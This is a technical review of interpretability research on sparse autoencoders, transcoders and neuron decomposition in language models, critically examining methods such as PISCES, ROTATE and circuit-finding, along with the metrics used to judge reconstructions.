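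Bricken and colleagues also tested promoted tokens in general. They gave a language model an explanation of a latent or neuron, based on the contexts where it fires, and asked it to tell the top promoted tokens from random ones. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where chance was 50%. So the latents promoted tokens that better matched the contexts they fired on. It's unclear how far this carries over to transcoders in large models, whose latents Shabalin and Piotrowski mostly compared by their inputs.

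A smaller study, *How polysemantic can one neuron be?* (Anders, 2024), suggests that one neuron can contribute to hundreds of latents. It examined a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 latents on the second MLP layer of a two-layer story model. Neuron 703 had the largest weight in the decoder vectors of 475 latents, including ones for "Once upon a time", for excitement that leads to an exclamation mark, and for actions and objects.

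The number is less significant than it sounds, because a neuron can have the largest weight in a latent while accounting for little of it. The latents that pointed most strongly towards neuron 703 were harder to interpret than the rest. This is weak evidence, since Anders based it on his own reading of around 150 latents, but it suggests that the more interpretable latents drew on many neurons.

### Splitting too far, and absorption

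A dictionary can also divide concepts that are better left whole. As a dictionary gets wider, several narrower latents often replace a latent for one concept, which researchers call feature splitting. In one of their wider dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B had one latent for tokens starting with a capital L and another for those starting with a lowercase l. They don't see this as a serious problem, because both latents are easy to identify. For a neuron that promotes forms of one word, such as the apology neuron, further splitting would mostly add latents to read without making the neuron clearer.

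Feature absorption is more troublesome because it makes latents misleading. It can occur when one concept always implies another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $c$ the direction for "short", and suppose that they have length one and are orthogonal. On the word "short", two separate latents would have activations of 1 each, so the L1 penalty would be proportional to 2. A single latent pointing along $p + c$ gives exactly the same output with an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$:

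$$1 \cdot p + 1 \cdot c \;=\; \sqrt{2}\,\cdot\frac{p + c}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The penalty falls by 29%, and the number of active latents falls from two to one. But the "starts with S" latent must now be inactive on "short", or the output would contain $p$ twice, so it looks like a general latent with an arbitrary exception.

Chanin and colleagues tested a sparse autoencoder in a small simulation with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the autoencoder merged their directions into one latent and suppressed the latent for the more general feature whenever the more specific feature was present.

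Chanin and colleagues then found the "short" example in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. One latent fired on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word fired instead. The decoder vector of the "short" latent pointed only weakly towards "starts with S" (a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of the general latent's), but the latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much in that direction. Removing the latent's contribution greatly weakened the model's ability to name the first letter, but removing everything except its "starts with S" component had no significant effect. This is strong evidence that the specific latent supplied the first-letter information that the general latent usually supplies.

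They found absorption in every sparse autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The Arabic latent has a similar gap: it did not fire on several examples of the prefix "al-", where another Arabic latent fired instead.

Absorption works against the purpose of splitting a multi-token neuron. The "short" latent promotes both what the general direction promotes and what is specific to "short", because merging them uses one fewer active latent. The pressure for sparsity, which is meant to separate concepts, can therefore also combine them. The same applies to a TopK transcoder, where the merged latent takes up one of the k places instead of two.

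Shabalin and Piotrowski report that neither feature splitting nor this kind of absorption appears in their transcoders by default, although NFT and SNRL can cause both. That would be an advantage over sparse autoencoders, but they state it only briefly, and they measured the other kind of absorption. Their examples also include some apparent splitting: two latents fire on "red" at the same time, and in layer 21, two Gemma Scope latents closely match the same line-position neuron but peak at slightly different positions. They describe such splitting of copies in Gemma Scope as rare, which is probably more accurate than saying it doesn't occur.

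The "red" latents could also be a case of absorption. Both of their decoder vectors include a substantial part of the colour neuron's output vector, and none of the three latents that Shabalin and Piotrowski describe for that prompt in the TopK transcoder is a general colour latent. If the dictionary contains a latent that fires on "blue" and "green" but not on "red", the "red" latents have probably taken over its role for "red". Running the transcoder on a list of colour words would be a simple test.

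## Can sparse autoencoder latents break up a neuron's weight vector?

Dictionaries are trained on the vectors that a model produces while processing text. But a neuron's output vector has as many dimensions as the residual stream, so researchers can also compare it with a dictionary's latents. If a neuron affects both riding words and parenting words, its weights might match one latent for each group. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) used latents this way to remove concepts from a model. Avrahamy and colleagues later compared such latents with the components that ROTATE finds without a dictionary. ROTATE did better, but the comparison covered only the neurons' input vectors, so it provides little evidence about separating the tokens that a neuron promotes.

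### Editing output vectors with latents

Gur-Arieh and colleagues wanted a model to forget one concept, such as Harry Potter, and keep its knowledge of similar ones. Deleting every neuron that promotes the concept would also delete whatever else those neurons promote. Their method, PISCES, is meant to remove only the concept from each neuron's output vector, using public SAEs trained on MLP layer outputs.

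The method first projects the decoder vectors onto the vocabulary and selects latents with many tokens related to the concept, which a person then checks. Next, it multiplies each neuron's output vector by the encoder matrix, which gives neuron $i$ a score for every latent $j$:

$$m_{ij} = e_j \cdot w_i .$$

A neuron qualifies for editing if its score for one of the selected latents is at least a set fraction of $\hat m_j$, the highest score of any neuron. PISCES replaces that score with $-\mu\,\hat m_j$, where $\mu$ sets the strength of the edit, and rebuilds the output vector from the decoder vectors:

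$$\bar w_i = \sum_j \bar m_{ij}\, d_j .$$

For gated neurons, PISCES reverses the sign of the edit if the neuron's activation is usually negative on text about the concept, because the edit would otherwise strengthen the concept.

Using the SAE on single neurons makes sense because the layer's output is a weighted sum of output vectors, so $m_{ij}$ is what neuron $i$ adds to latent $j$'s encoder product per unit of activation. But a high score doesn't mean the latent is part of the neuron. In the constructed example, where each of three neurons is either off or has an activation of 1, the latent that promotes only token A could have the encoder vector $(\tfrac34, -\tfrac14, -\tfrac14)$ and a bias of −2. Each neuron then has a score of 1, but the latent is active only when all three fire, so neuron 1 never activates it alone.

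Gur-Arieh and colleagues used PISCES to erase eleven concepts from Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-it, and asked each edited model fifty questions about the erased concept. Accuracy fell to 14.3% of its original level in Gemma and 7.7% in Llama. On similar topics (such as *The Lord of the Rings* after erasing Harry Potter), the models kept 84.1% and 87.6% of their accuracy. RMU, a rival method that fine-tunes the model, did worse in Gemma but almost as well in Llama, with 8.3% on the concept and 86.7% on similar topics. PISCES had a clearer advantage in Llama after further training on related text that didn't contain the answers. Accuracy on the erased concept recovered to 65.4% of its original level with PISCES, and to at least 93% with each of the four rival methods.

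This is good evidence, from the running model, that latents can locate a concept in output vectors precisely enough to be useful, but weaker evidence that they divide a neuron into its parts. PISCES does more than remove the concept. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried values of $\mu$ from 4 to 50, so an edited neuron suppresses the concept much more strongly than any neuron originally promoted it. None of the rival methods deletes whole output vectors, so we can't tell how much PISCES gains by editing part of a neuron instead of removing all of it.

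The results also depend on how clearly the dictionary's latents represent a concept. PISCES did well on golf and baseball, which had clear latents, and worse on uranium, which didn't. Rebuilding an output vector from latents introduces errors, so PISCES edits as few neurons as possible. Across the eleven concepts, the model tended to lose more general knowledge when more latents were selected (correlation −0.64).

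### Can an SAE handle a vector it wasn't trained on?

An SAE can give misleading results on vectors unlike its training data. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, showed this for steering vectors, which researchers add to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. They made a steering vector for Gemma 2 2B by subtracting the model's activations on one set of prompts from those on a contrasting set. When they ran an SAE on this vector, the most active latent had an activation of 95.04. The same latent had an activation of 89.06 on a vector of zeros, so most of the apparent decomposition came from the encoder's bias.

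Lengthening the steering vector didn't solve the problem. Ordinary activations share some components across all prompts, and the encoder's bias offsets them. The subtraction had removed these components from the steering vector, so the bias had nothing to offset.

Neuron weights probably have the same problem. Avrahamy and colleagues report that output vectors in Gemma-2-2B-it have lengths of about 0.5 to 2, compared with 100 to 150 for token embeddings, so a full encoder's bias could easily overwhelm them. PISCES should avoid this because Gur-Arieh and colleagues define its scores using only the encoder matrix.

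Mayne and colleagues found a second problem, which is harder to avoid. A steering vector can point away from a latent's direction, but an SAE can't give a latent a negative activation, so it may activate an unrelated latent that happens to point the opposite way. A neuron's output vector can also point away from a concept. For example, neuron 6528 in Gemma-2-2B-it suppresses riding and machinery words when its activation is positive, so latents that promote those words should have negative products with its output vector. A method that kept only the latents with the largest positive products would find the parenting words but miss the riding and machinery words.

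### How ROTATE works

ROTATE needs neither a dictionary nor any text. It takes one weight vector $w$ and looks for nearby directions whose vocabulary projections have high kurtosis, on the assumption that such directions represent single concepts. Each search starts with a random vector $h$ and computes

$$v = wR, \qquad R = I - \frac{2\,h h^{\top}}{\lVert h \rVert^2}.$$

The Householder matrix $R$ reflects $w$ in the plane perpendicular to $h$. A reflection doesn't change a vector's length, and a suitable $h$ can turn $w$ into any other vector of the same length. ROTATE can therefore search every direction. This explains why Avrahamy and colleagues saw practically no difference when they used two reflections, which make a rotation.

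Gradient descent then adjusts $h$, for up to 3,000 steps, to minimise

$$-\lambda \log\big(1 + \text{Kurt}(vU)\big) + 1 - \cos(v, w).$$

The first term rewards high kurtosis and the second penalises moving away from the neuron. For example, with $\lambda = 0.3$, raising the kurtosis from 1 to 10 lowers the first term by 0.51, which reduces the total loss if the cosine similarity falls by less than 0.51. Minimising the two terms together gives one vocabulary channel.

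Repeating the search from a new random $h$ mostly finds the same channel again. ROTATE therefore masks the tokens with extreme scores, such as those more than four standard deviations from the mean, so they no longer count towards the kurtosis. The next search has to find a direction with different extreme tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues ran 50 searches per weight vector.

To measure how much of the weight vector the channels recover, they summed its projections onto the channels to get a reconstruction $\hat w$ and calculated the explained norm, $1 - \lVert w - \hat w \rVert / \lVert w \rVert$. After 20 searches on gate vectors, the explained norm was 0.78 with masking and 0.19 without. Masking also worked better than subtracting each channel from $w$ before the next search, the usual approach in older methods of this kind.

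After 50 searches, the reconstruction had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the original vector and an explained norm above 0.7. The loss pulls every channel towards $w$, which could by itself produce values close to these. If fifty vectors each had a similarity of 0.4 to $w$ and were otherwise random, their average would have a similarity of about 0.95 and, when scaled to the best length, an explained norm of about 0.69.

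The channels seem reproducible. Avrahamy and colleagues ran ROTATE four times on each of 50 gate vectors and matched the channels from different runs. Matched channels had an average cosine similarity of 0.9, and their top tokens overlapped heavily. But the unembedding matrix is the same for every neuron and may have high-kurtosis directions of its own, which ROTATE could find near almost any vector. Running ROTATE on random vectors would show how much the channels depend on the neuron.

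### Comparing channels with latents on the input side

Avrahamy and colleagues compared the two approaches on 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. They decomposed the neurons' gate vectors, which mostly determine whether a neuron fires. For the SAE baseline, they used public SAEs trained on the residual stream and selected the 15 latents most aligned with each gate vector.

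They present this baseline as the method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, but PISCES used SAEs trained on MLP outputs and applied them to output vectors. It is also unclear which latent vectors they compared with the gate vector, since their main text describes encoder vectors and their appendix decoder vectors. Decoder vectors would make more sense. If the stream is roughly $\sum_j f_j d_j$, and we ignore normalisation, the gate product is roughly

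$$w^{\text{gate}} \cdot x \approx \sum_j f_j\,\big(w^{\text{gate}} \cdot d_j\big),$$

so each product $w^{\text{gate}} \cdot d_j$ gives the effect of latent $j$ on the neuron per unit of activation. A latent could still rank highly without mattering much, if it rarely fires or fires only weakly.

The faithfulness score measures whether the concept in a channel's description activates the neuron. A language model writes the description from the channel's top 50 tokens and from texts that align with the channel, so this step does use data. A language model then writes 40 sentences that fit the description and 40 that don't. The channel passes if the neuron's peak activation is significantly higher (at the 5% level) on the sentences that fit. The score is the share of channels that pass.

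The completeness score measures how well the channels cover the texts that activate the neuron. For each of 100 texts sampled from the 1,000 that activate the neuron most strongly, the researchers picked the channel with the largest product with the residual stream. A language model then tried to identify that channel's description among five, with the other four taken from other neurons. The score is the share of correct choices, and random guessing gives 0.20.

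In the table, the first SAE figure uses existing descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents. The second uses descriptions written the same way as ROTATE's.

| Model and layer | Faithfulness, ROTATE | Faithfulness, SAE latents | Faithfulness, random | Completeness, ROTATE | Completeness, SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 18 | 0.71 | 0.45 / 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.44 / 0.40 |
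| Llama, 22 | 0.58 | 0.41 / 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.41 / 0.40 |
| Gemma, 4 | 0.46 | 0.33 / 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.42 / 0.36 |
| Gemma, 18 | 0.47 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.49 / 0.42 |

ROTATE scored higher in every layer, and the second SAE figure shows that its lead doesn't come from how the descriptions were written. Still, about half of its channels in Gemma failed the faithfulness test. The random baseline passed 17% to 25% of the time. We would expect only 5% if the two sets of sentences were equally likely to activate the neuron, so some passes probably have little to do with the channel.

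The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the SAEs, which were trained to reconstruct the residual stream, while ROTATE fits each neuron separately. ROTATE had 50 channels to choose from for each text, compared with 15 latents. This probably helped its completeness score but may have hurt its faithfulness score, since the later channels tend to contribute less. The 15 latents could also be near-duplicates, whereas masking forces the channels apart. The SAE latents may also have been matched to the wrong texts. If Avrahamy and colleagues used the same rule for latents as for channels, they ignored the encoder's bias, so a latent could have a large product with the stream on text where it isn't active. A stronger baseline would choose a small set of latents that jointly reconstruct the gate vector, and would allow negative coefficients.

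The language model judge seems less of a problem than the design of the test. On 50 completeness questions that three people also answered, the judge agreed with the human answers at least as well as the people agreed with each other. But the wrong descriptions in the test come from other neurons, so the judge never has to distinguish between two channels of the same neuron. Fifty channels that all represented the neuron's most common theme could get a good score without splitting the neuron.

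An ablation experiment gives better evidence that the channels divide a neuron's inputs. Avrahamy and colleagues assigned each of a neuron's 1,000 strongest texts to its best-matching channel, then removed one channel at a time from the weight vector:

$$w_{\text{ablated}} = w - (w \cdot v)\,v .$$

Removing a channel reduced the neuron's activation almost to zero on texts assigned to that channel and hardly changed it on the others. This is partly expected, because each text is assigned to the channel with which it has the largest product. But this alone wouldn't guarantee that removing one channel eliminates nearly all of the activation.

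In the five other layers that Avrahamy and colleagues tested, ROTATE's completeness was between 36% and 44%, lower than all four results in the table.

They also combined the channels into a single description of each neuron and had a language model compare it with existing descriptions based on strongly activating texts. ROTATE's descriptions did best against the most optimised of these on moderately activating texts, where they won 63% to 69% of the comparisons. This fits the finding that neurons have more mixed meanings at weaker activations. However, they told the model that a description should win if any one of its themes fitted the text, with no penalty for the others, which favours long lists. One winning description covered the word "the" and ten other themes, including code overrides, logins and cardinal directions.

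### Removing components from the output vector

Output vectors need a different test, because all of a neuron's output channels contribute whenever it fires. Avrahamy and colleagues used Patchscopes, which gets a model to express a vector in words. They gave the model a prompt in which each word was followed by an arrow and the same word again. The prompt ended with a placeholder, whose vector they replaced with the neuron's output vector multiplied by 400. The model then tended to produce words related to that vector. They counted how many of the generated tokens were among a channel's top 50 tokens, removed the channel from the output vector, and counted again.

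Removing a channel reduced the share of the tokens it promoted by 87% to 90% on average, depending on the layer. Removing a different channel from the same neuron increased that share by 14% to 24%. For neuron 9005 in Gemma-2-2B-it, removing the channel for "wasn't" and "didn't" reduced the share of such tokens from about 18% to about 2%.

The increase arises because the other tokens take up the share that the removed group loses. If that group's share falls from 18% to 2% and the other tokens keep their relative proportions, each of their shares grows by about 20%. But the changes varied widely. The standard deviations for removing a different channel were between 55 and 60 percentage points, so the shares of some channels' tokens must have changed a great deal when the researchers removed a supposedly separate channel. If the changes were roughly normally distributed, at least a third of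 them would be decreases.

ROTATE's design also makes a good result likely. A channel's top tokens are by definition the ones it scores highest, so subtracting the channel lowers the neuron's scores for those tokens. Masking encourages different channels to have different top tokens. The experiment confirms that both effects are large enough to change the model's output, but many other ways of dividing the vector could pass the same test.

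The test may also not reflect what happens in the running model for other reasons. It inserts the output vector at the model's first layer, in place of a token's embedding, whereas a neuron in layer 18 only affects later layers. This substitution is easier to justify in Gemma, which uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, than in Llama, which uses separate ones. The test also leaves out the other neurons, which may cancel or reinforce a channel's effect.

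A neuron may not even promote all the tokens in its channels. For 20 gate vectors in Gemma-2-2B-it, Avrahamy and colleagues checked where each channel's top 50 tokens ranked in the projection of the whole vector. About 97% of them ranked outside the top 200, and the median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. They take this as a sign that ROTATE finds tokens that the ordinary projection misses. The same result for output vectors would be a problem, because a token in the middle of the neuron's list gets no particular boost when the neuron fires, even if it scores high in one channel, since the other channels cancel it out. The median doesn't show that the tokens are in the middle, because they could be divided between the two ends of the list. Repeating the analysis on output vectors would show whether the neuron promotes them.

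Avrahamy and colleagues did not run the output test on SAE latents, so there is no direct comparison of the two methods on promoted tokens. PISCES could provide one, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed it to work with other decompositions in place of the SAE. Researchers could remove the same concept from the same output vectors, once with SAE latents and once with ROTATE's channels, and measure which token probabilities change when the model runs.

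## How much of the MLP's output do the latents reconstruct?

A dictionary that dropped a neuron's second group of tokens could appear to have separated the two groups, so we need to know how much of the layer's output the latents reproduce. FVU and KL divergence both measure this for a whole layer or model, but they often disagree, and neither measures how well the latents reproduce an individual neuron's contribution.

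### Why FVU and KL can disagree

Suppose an MLP layer's output has two coordinates. The first, $r$, is either 1 or −1. The model adds $r$ to the logit of token A and subtracts it from the logit of token B. The second, $n$, is either 3 or −3 and has no effect on later computation in the model. If all four combinations are equally common, the total variance of the output is $1 + 9 = 10$. The table compares two imperfect reconstructions.

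| Reconstruction | Squared error | FVU | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ correct, $n$ always 0 | 9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| $n$ correct, $r$ always 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.33 |

The first reconstruction misses 90% of the variance but leaves every prediction unchanged. The second has an FVU nine times lower, but it gives A and B a probability of 50% each, while the model gives them 88% and 12%.

In real models, directions don't divide cleanly into those that affect the predictions and those that don't, but some errors have almost no effect, such as one that raises every logit equally.

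KL also gives little weight to tokens that are unlikely in context, which is a problem for multi-token neurons. Suppose a neuron raises the logits of "ride" and "mechanical" by 2 each in a sentence about ponies, where "mechanical" has a probability of 0.00001 even with this boost. A dictionary that kept the boost for "ride" and left out the boost for "mechanical" would have a KL of only about 0.00001. So KL can be low even when the dictionary loses some of the tokens a neuron promotes. The missing boost would increase FVU, but we couldn't tell from FVU which tokens were missing.

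### Neurons and transcoders in Gemma 3 4B

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with sparsified neurons on both measures. Without any training, the top-$k$ neurons of Gemma 3 4B have a high KL and an FVU above 1, which means they reconstruct the output worse than always predicting its average would.

Shabalin and Piotrowski think the likely cause is the extra normalisation that Gemma 3 applies to each MLP layer's output. A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that normalisation gives both the true output and the top-$k$ sum a length of one, that their cosine similarity is $c$, and that the average output is small. The FVU is then about $2 - 2c$, which is above 1 whenever $c$ is below 0.5. Shrinking the top-$k$ sum to length $c$, which minimises the error, reduces the FVU to about $1 - c^2$. With $c = 0.4$, it falls from 1.2 to 0.84. In this example, the top-$k$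 sum points in a somewhat useful direction, but normalisation makes it too long.

Correcting the neurons' summed output with the learned linear map $W_{\text{recon}}$ brings their KL below that of transcoders, but their FVU remains substantially higher. Adding more terms, such as a skip path from the layer's input, lowers FVU without improving KL. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same pattern in other models. They conclude that the most active neurons already contain what matters for the model's predictions, and that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

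The second conclusion seems plausible, but the comparison gives the neurons an advantage. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the linear map on a combination of FVU and KL, using about 160 million tokens of web text, whereas transcoders normally learn only to reconstruct the layer's output. Training on KL can move errors into directions that later layers don't use, as in the first row of the table above. A fairer test would give the transcoders a linear map trained in the same way. The current comparison shows that neurons with a linear map trained partly on KL outperform ordinary transcoders, but not that neurons are the better basis for a replacement.

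How much worse the neurons do on FVU is also unclear. According to the main text, the extra terms close some of the gap. The appendix ranks transcoders between the linear map alone and the linear map with a skip path, which would mean that neurons with a skip path beat transcoders on FVU too.

### The layer-22 figures

Shabalin and Piotrowski also give exact figures for individual transcoders, measured on a million tokens of held-out text. The FVU figures are for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B.

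| Transcoder | Active latents | FVU | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 64 | 0.166 | 0.77 |
| TopK | 32 | 0.195 | 1.29 |
| TopK, started at neurons | 32 | 0.209 | 1.16 |
| NFT | 32 | 0.221 | 1.15 |
| SNRL | 32 | 0.213 | 1.38 |
| Gemma Scope, small | 47 | 0.156 | 4.59 |
| Gemma Scope, large | 154 | 0.106 | 1.23 |

The small Gemma Scope transcoder has a slightly lower FVU than the 64-latent TopK transcoder but six times the KL (4.59 compared with 0.77). A KL of 4.59 is very high. It means that the altered model gives the tokens the original would have produced about 1% of their original probability, taking the geometric mean. For a KL of 0.77, the figure is 46%.

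However, the two FVU figures aren't comparable. Gemma Scope transcoders predict the layer's output after the extra normalisation, and Shabalin and Piotrowski warn that they measured their transcoders against a different target. They also tested their transcoders on held-out text from the training corpus, which gave those transcoders an advantage.

It is also uncertain how many layers they replaced to obtain the KL figures. I think the answer is probably all of them.

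They describe replacement as a property of the whole model, and they trained five transcoders on every layer of Gemma 3 4B, the same number of their own transcoders that the table lists. When Paulo and colleagues replaced a single layer of Gemma 2 2B, the loss rose by at most 1.6%, so a KL of 0.77 would be surprisingly large for one layer. If every layer was replaced, the two columns measure different things, and the small Gemma Scope transcoder could be adequate at layer 22 but much worse at other layers.

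The TopK, NFT and SNRL rows are easier to compare because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained them the same way, apart from the changes being tested. Among the rows with 32 active latents, the standard transcoder has the lowest FVU, but NFT and the transcoder that started at neurons both have a lower KL. The differences are small. SNRL does worse than the standard transcoder on both measures, but tying latents to active neurons, as NFT does, doesn't seem to harm the model's predictions.

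### Replacing every MLP layer

When transcoders replace every layer, each one receives an input that the earlier reconstructions have altered. It was not trained on such inputs, so errors can compound.

Ameisen and colleagues ran this test on an 18-layer research model in which 17 layers have an MLP. With their largest cross-layer transcoder, which has 10 million latents in total, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. Fairly good reconstructions in each layer can add up to a poor replacement. If each of 17 layers independently preserved the top prediction 96% of the time, all 17 together would preserve it about 50% of the time.

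Ameisen and colleagues measured the 50% match rate only on prompts where the original model was correct but less than 80% confident, so it isn't a rate for ordinary text. Leaving out easy tokens probably lowered the rate, and leaving out the model's mistakes may have raised it.

Match rates improved with the number of latents, and cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer ones. Both did much better than neurons, but the neuron baseline was weak. It set every activation below a single model-wide threshold to zero, with no learned correction. This is close to the untrained baseline that also failed in Gemma 3 4B.

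### Error terms

A replacement that disagrees with the model half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular prediction. Circuit studies therefore add the missing part back. For one fixed prompt, Ameisen and colleagues run the original model, record each layer's output $y^{\ell}$, and compute the error

$$\varepsilon^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat y^{\ell}$$

at every token position. They then treat $\varepsilon^{\ell}$ as a constant and add it to the reconstruction. They also fix the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at their original values. The result, which they call a local replacement model, has exactly the same activations and logits as the original on that prompt.

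This exact match is not evidence of a good dictionary. A transcoder that always output zero would match just as well, because the error term would contain the whole MLP output. The important quantity is how much of the prediction depends on the error terms. In an attribution graph, error terms are nodes with outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to one ends there without an explanation.

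Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores. For each node, they take the absolute strengths of its incoming connections and scale them to sum to one. Every path back from the prediction ends at either a token of the prompt or an error node, and the replacement score is the share of influence on the prediction that comes from the tokens. The completeness score is more lenient. It is the share of each node's direct input that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes.

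The replacement score can be much lower than the completeness score, even in a short chain. Suppose a token activates one latent, that latent activates a second, and the second promotes the answer. If error nodes supply 20% of the input at each of these three steps, the completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$.

In an example that Ameisen and colleagues give, the scores were as follows.

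| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Shorter paths could explain most of the cross-layer transcoder's lead. Elsewhere, Ameisen and colleagues report average path lengths of 2.3 steps for cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 for per-layer ones. Raising the completeness scores to these powers gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the actual replacement scores. If this is right, each step is about equally complete with either kind of transcoder, and the cross-layer one scores higher mainly because its paths have fewer steps. Shorter paths are an improvement only if the original model doesn't use the missing steps.

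Shabalin and Piotrowski report median replacement scores on short prompts for nine public transcoders, ranging from 0.40 for Qwen 3 14B to 0.66 for the two cross-layer transcoders. Error terms therefore account for between a third and three fifths of the influence. Within the Gemma 3 family, the score falls from 0.62 in the 1B model to 0.49 in the 27B model. With between 10 and 100 active units per token, Gemma Scope transcoders had higher scores than sparsified neurons, but the TopK transcoders did not. Keeping more neurons can always reduce the error, since the score reaches 1 when all are kept.

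Sometimes the error terms hide nearly everything of interest. Ameisen and colleagues describe a case where the model refused a request for malware, and the request was written with scrambled capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

Error terms can also make multi-token neurons seem to promote fewer tokens than they do. If the active latents reproduce a neuron's boost for "ride" but not its boost for "mechanical", the missing boost goes into the error term $\varepsilon^{\ell}$. The final logits are still correct, and each latent in the graph seems to promote a single concept. Multiplying the error by the unembedding matrix would reveal the missing tokens, at least in late layers.

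### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

A set of units can be enough for one behaviour even if it reconstructs little of a layer's output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject. They used pairs of sentence beginnings that differ in whether a noun is singular or plural, such as "The parent" and "The parents". The model should give "is" a higher probability than "are" after the first, and the reverse after the second. Some beginnings also contain a distracting noun, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

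For each of four sentence types, they chose neurons using 300 pairs and tested them on another 40. The measure $m$ is the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. To test a circuit $C$, they set every neuron outside it to its average activation and calculated

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron set to its average. A value of 1 means that the circuit restores the model's whole preference for the correct form. They also did the reverse, setting only the circuit's neurons to their averages, which should remove the preference.

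With about 200 of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons, the results were nearly perfect on both tests. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two units, so the number of different neurons may be smaller.

This is strong evidence that neurons can form small circuits, but it doesn't contradict the high FVU of top-$k$ neurons. Arora and colleagues chose neurons for their effect on one pair of verb forms in sentences built from templates. Neurons outside the circuit still contribute their average output, and the attention layers still work. The measure also covers only the two verb forms. A neuron that promoted "are" along with twenty unrelated words would still count as part of the circuit, so the result doesn't show whether these neurons have one function or several.

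### Why earlier comparisons favoured SAEs

Earlier work on the same benchmark found that circuits of SAE latents were far smaller than circuits of neurons. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to two choices.

More importantly, the earlier comparisons treated the coordinates of the MLP layer's output vector as neurons, instead of using the neuron activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the output has 4,096 coordinates, and each one mixes contributions from all 14,336 neurons in the layer. If a behaviour depends on a single neuron whose effect is spread evenly over all the coordinates, a circuit made of neurons needs one unit, while a circuit made of output coordinates needs 3,687 to capture 90% of the effect.

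Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to the nonlinearity, which acts on each neuron separately and so favors assigning functions to individual neurons. Nothing comparable acts on the individual coordinates of the output. In their experiments, circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than those made of output coordinates. Using activations instead of outputs removed most of the SAEs' advantage.

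Arora and colleagues also had to choose how to find the important units. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a unit's activation in small steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the paired sentence, and averages the gradient of $m$ along the way. They used ten steps, and the estimates can be noisy in deep models. They switched to RelP, which needs only one gradient calculation. RelP multiplies the change in a unit's activation by the gradient in a simplified model, where attention weights, normalisation factors and the nonlinear part of each activation function stay fixed.

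RelP also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities, as gated neurons do. For a product $g_i u_i$, each factor times its gradient equals $g_i u_i$, so without the halving, the two factors together would get twice the product's credit.

With RelP, neuron circuits became about as small as circuits made of latents from SAEs on the MLP output. The SAEs had some advantage because their error terms were allowed in the circuit. The comparison didn't include transcoders, so it doesn't show whether transcoder latents could form smaller circuits.

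### Recovering the output of a single neuron

None of the studies discussed here directly measures how much of an individual neuron's output a transcoder recovers. FVU for the whole layer is a poor substitute because neurons differ so much in how strongly they fire. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that average squared activation varies by four orders of magnitude across neurons in layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B. A dictionary could therefore fail to reconstruct the output of many weakly firing neurons with hardly any effect on FVU.

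The number of copies doesn't measure how much of the MLP's output the latents reconstruct either, because neuron-aligned latents in Gemma Scope fire about a third as often as their neurons. When a neuron fires and its latent doesn't, other latents must supply the neuron's output, or it becomes part of the error.

The closest evidence comes from the four imitations of layer 17, which Shabalin and Piotrowski call students. The table shows how many of the original neurons each student copied, at a threshold of 0.7. The third column gives that number as a share of the student's own neurons, assuming each copy is a different neuron. The last column shows how well an original neuron's average squared activation predicts whether the student represents it (0.5 is chance).

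| Neurons in student | Original neurons copied (%) | Share of student (%) | AUC of squared activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,240 | 72.6 | 73 | 0.73 |
| 5,120 | 28.2 | 56 | 0.83 |
| 2,560 | 6.3 | 25 | 0.90 |
| 1,280 | 0.9 | 7 | 0.94 |

A student with 1,280 neurons could copy at most 12.5% of the original ones, so some decline is inevitable. But the third column also falls, so copies take up a smaller share of the capacity in narrower students. FVU rises only from 0.023 for the widest student to 0.152 for the narrowest.

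To find out whether a student reproduces a neuron's output without copying the neuron, Shabalin and Piotrowski define a measure called separation. Let $s_i$ be the component of the layer's output along neuron $i$'s output vector. They compare tokens where the neuron is among the 32 most active in the original layer with all other tokens:

$$D_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[s_i \mid \text{neuron } i \text{ in top 32}] - \mathbb{E}[s_i \mid \text{otherwise}]}{\text{std}(s_i)} .$$

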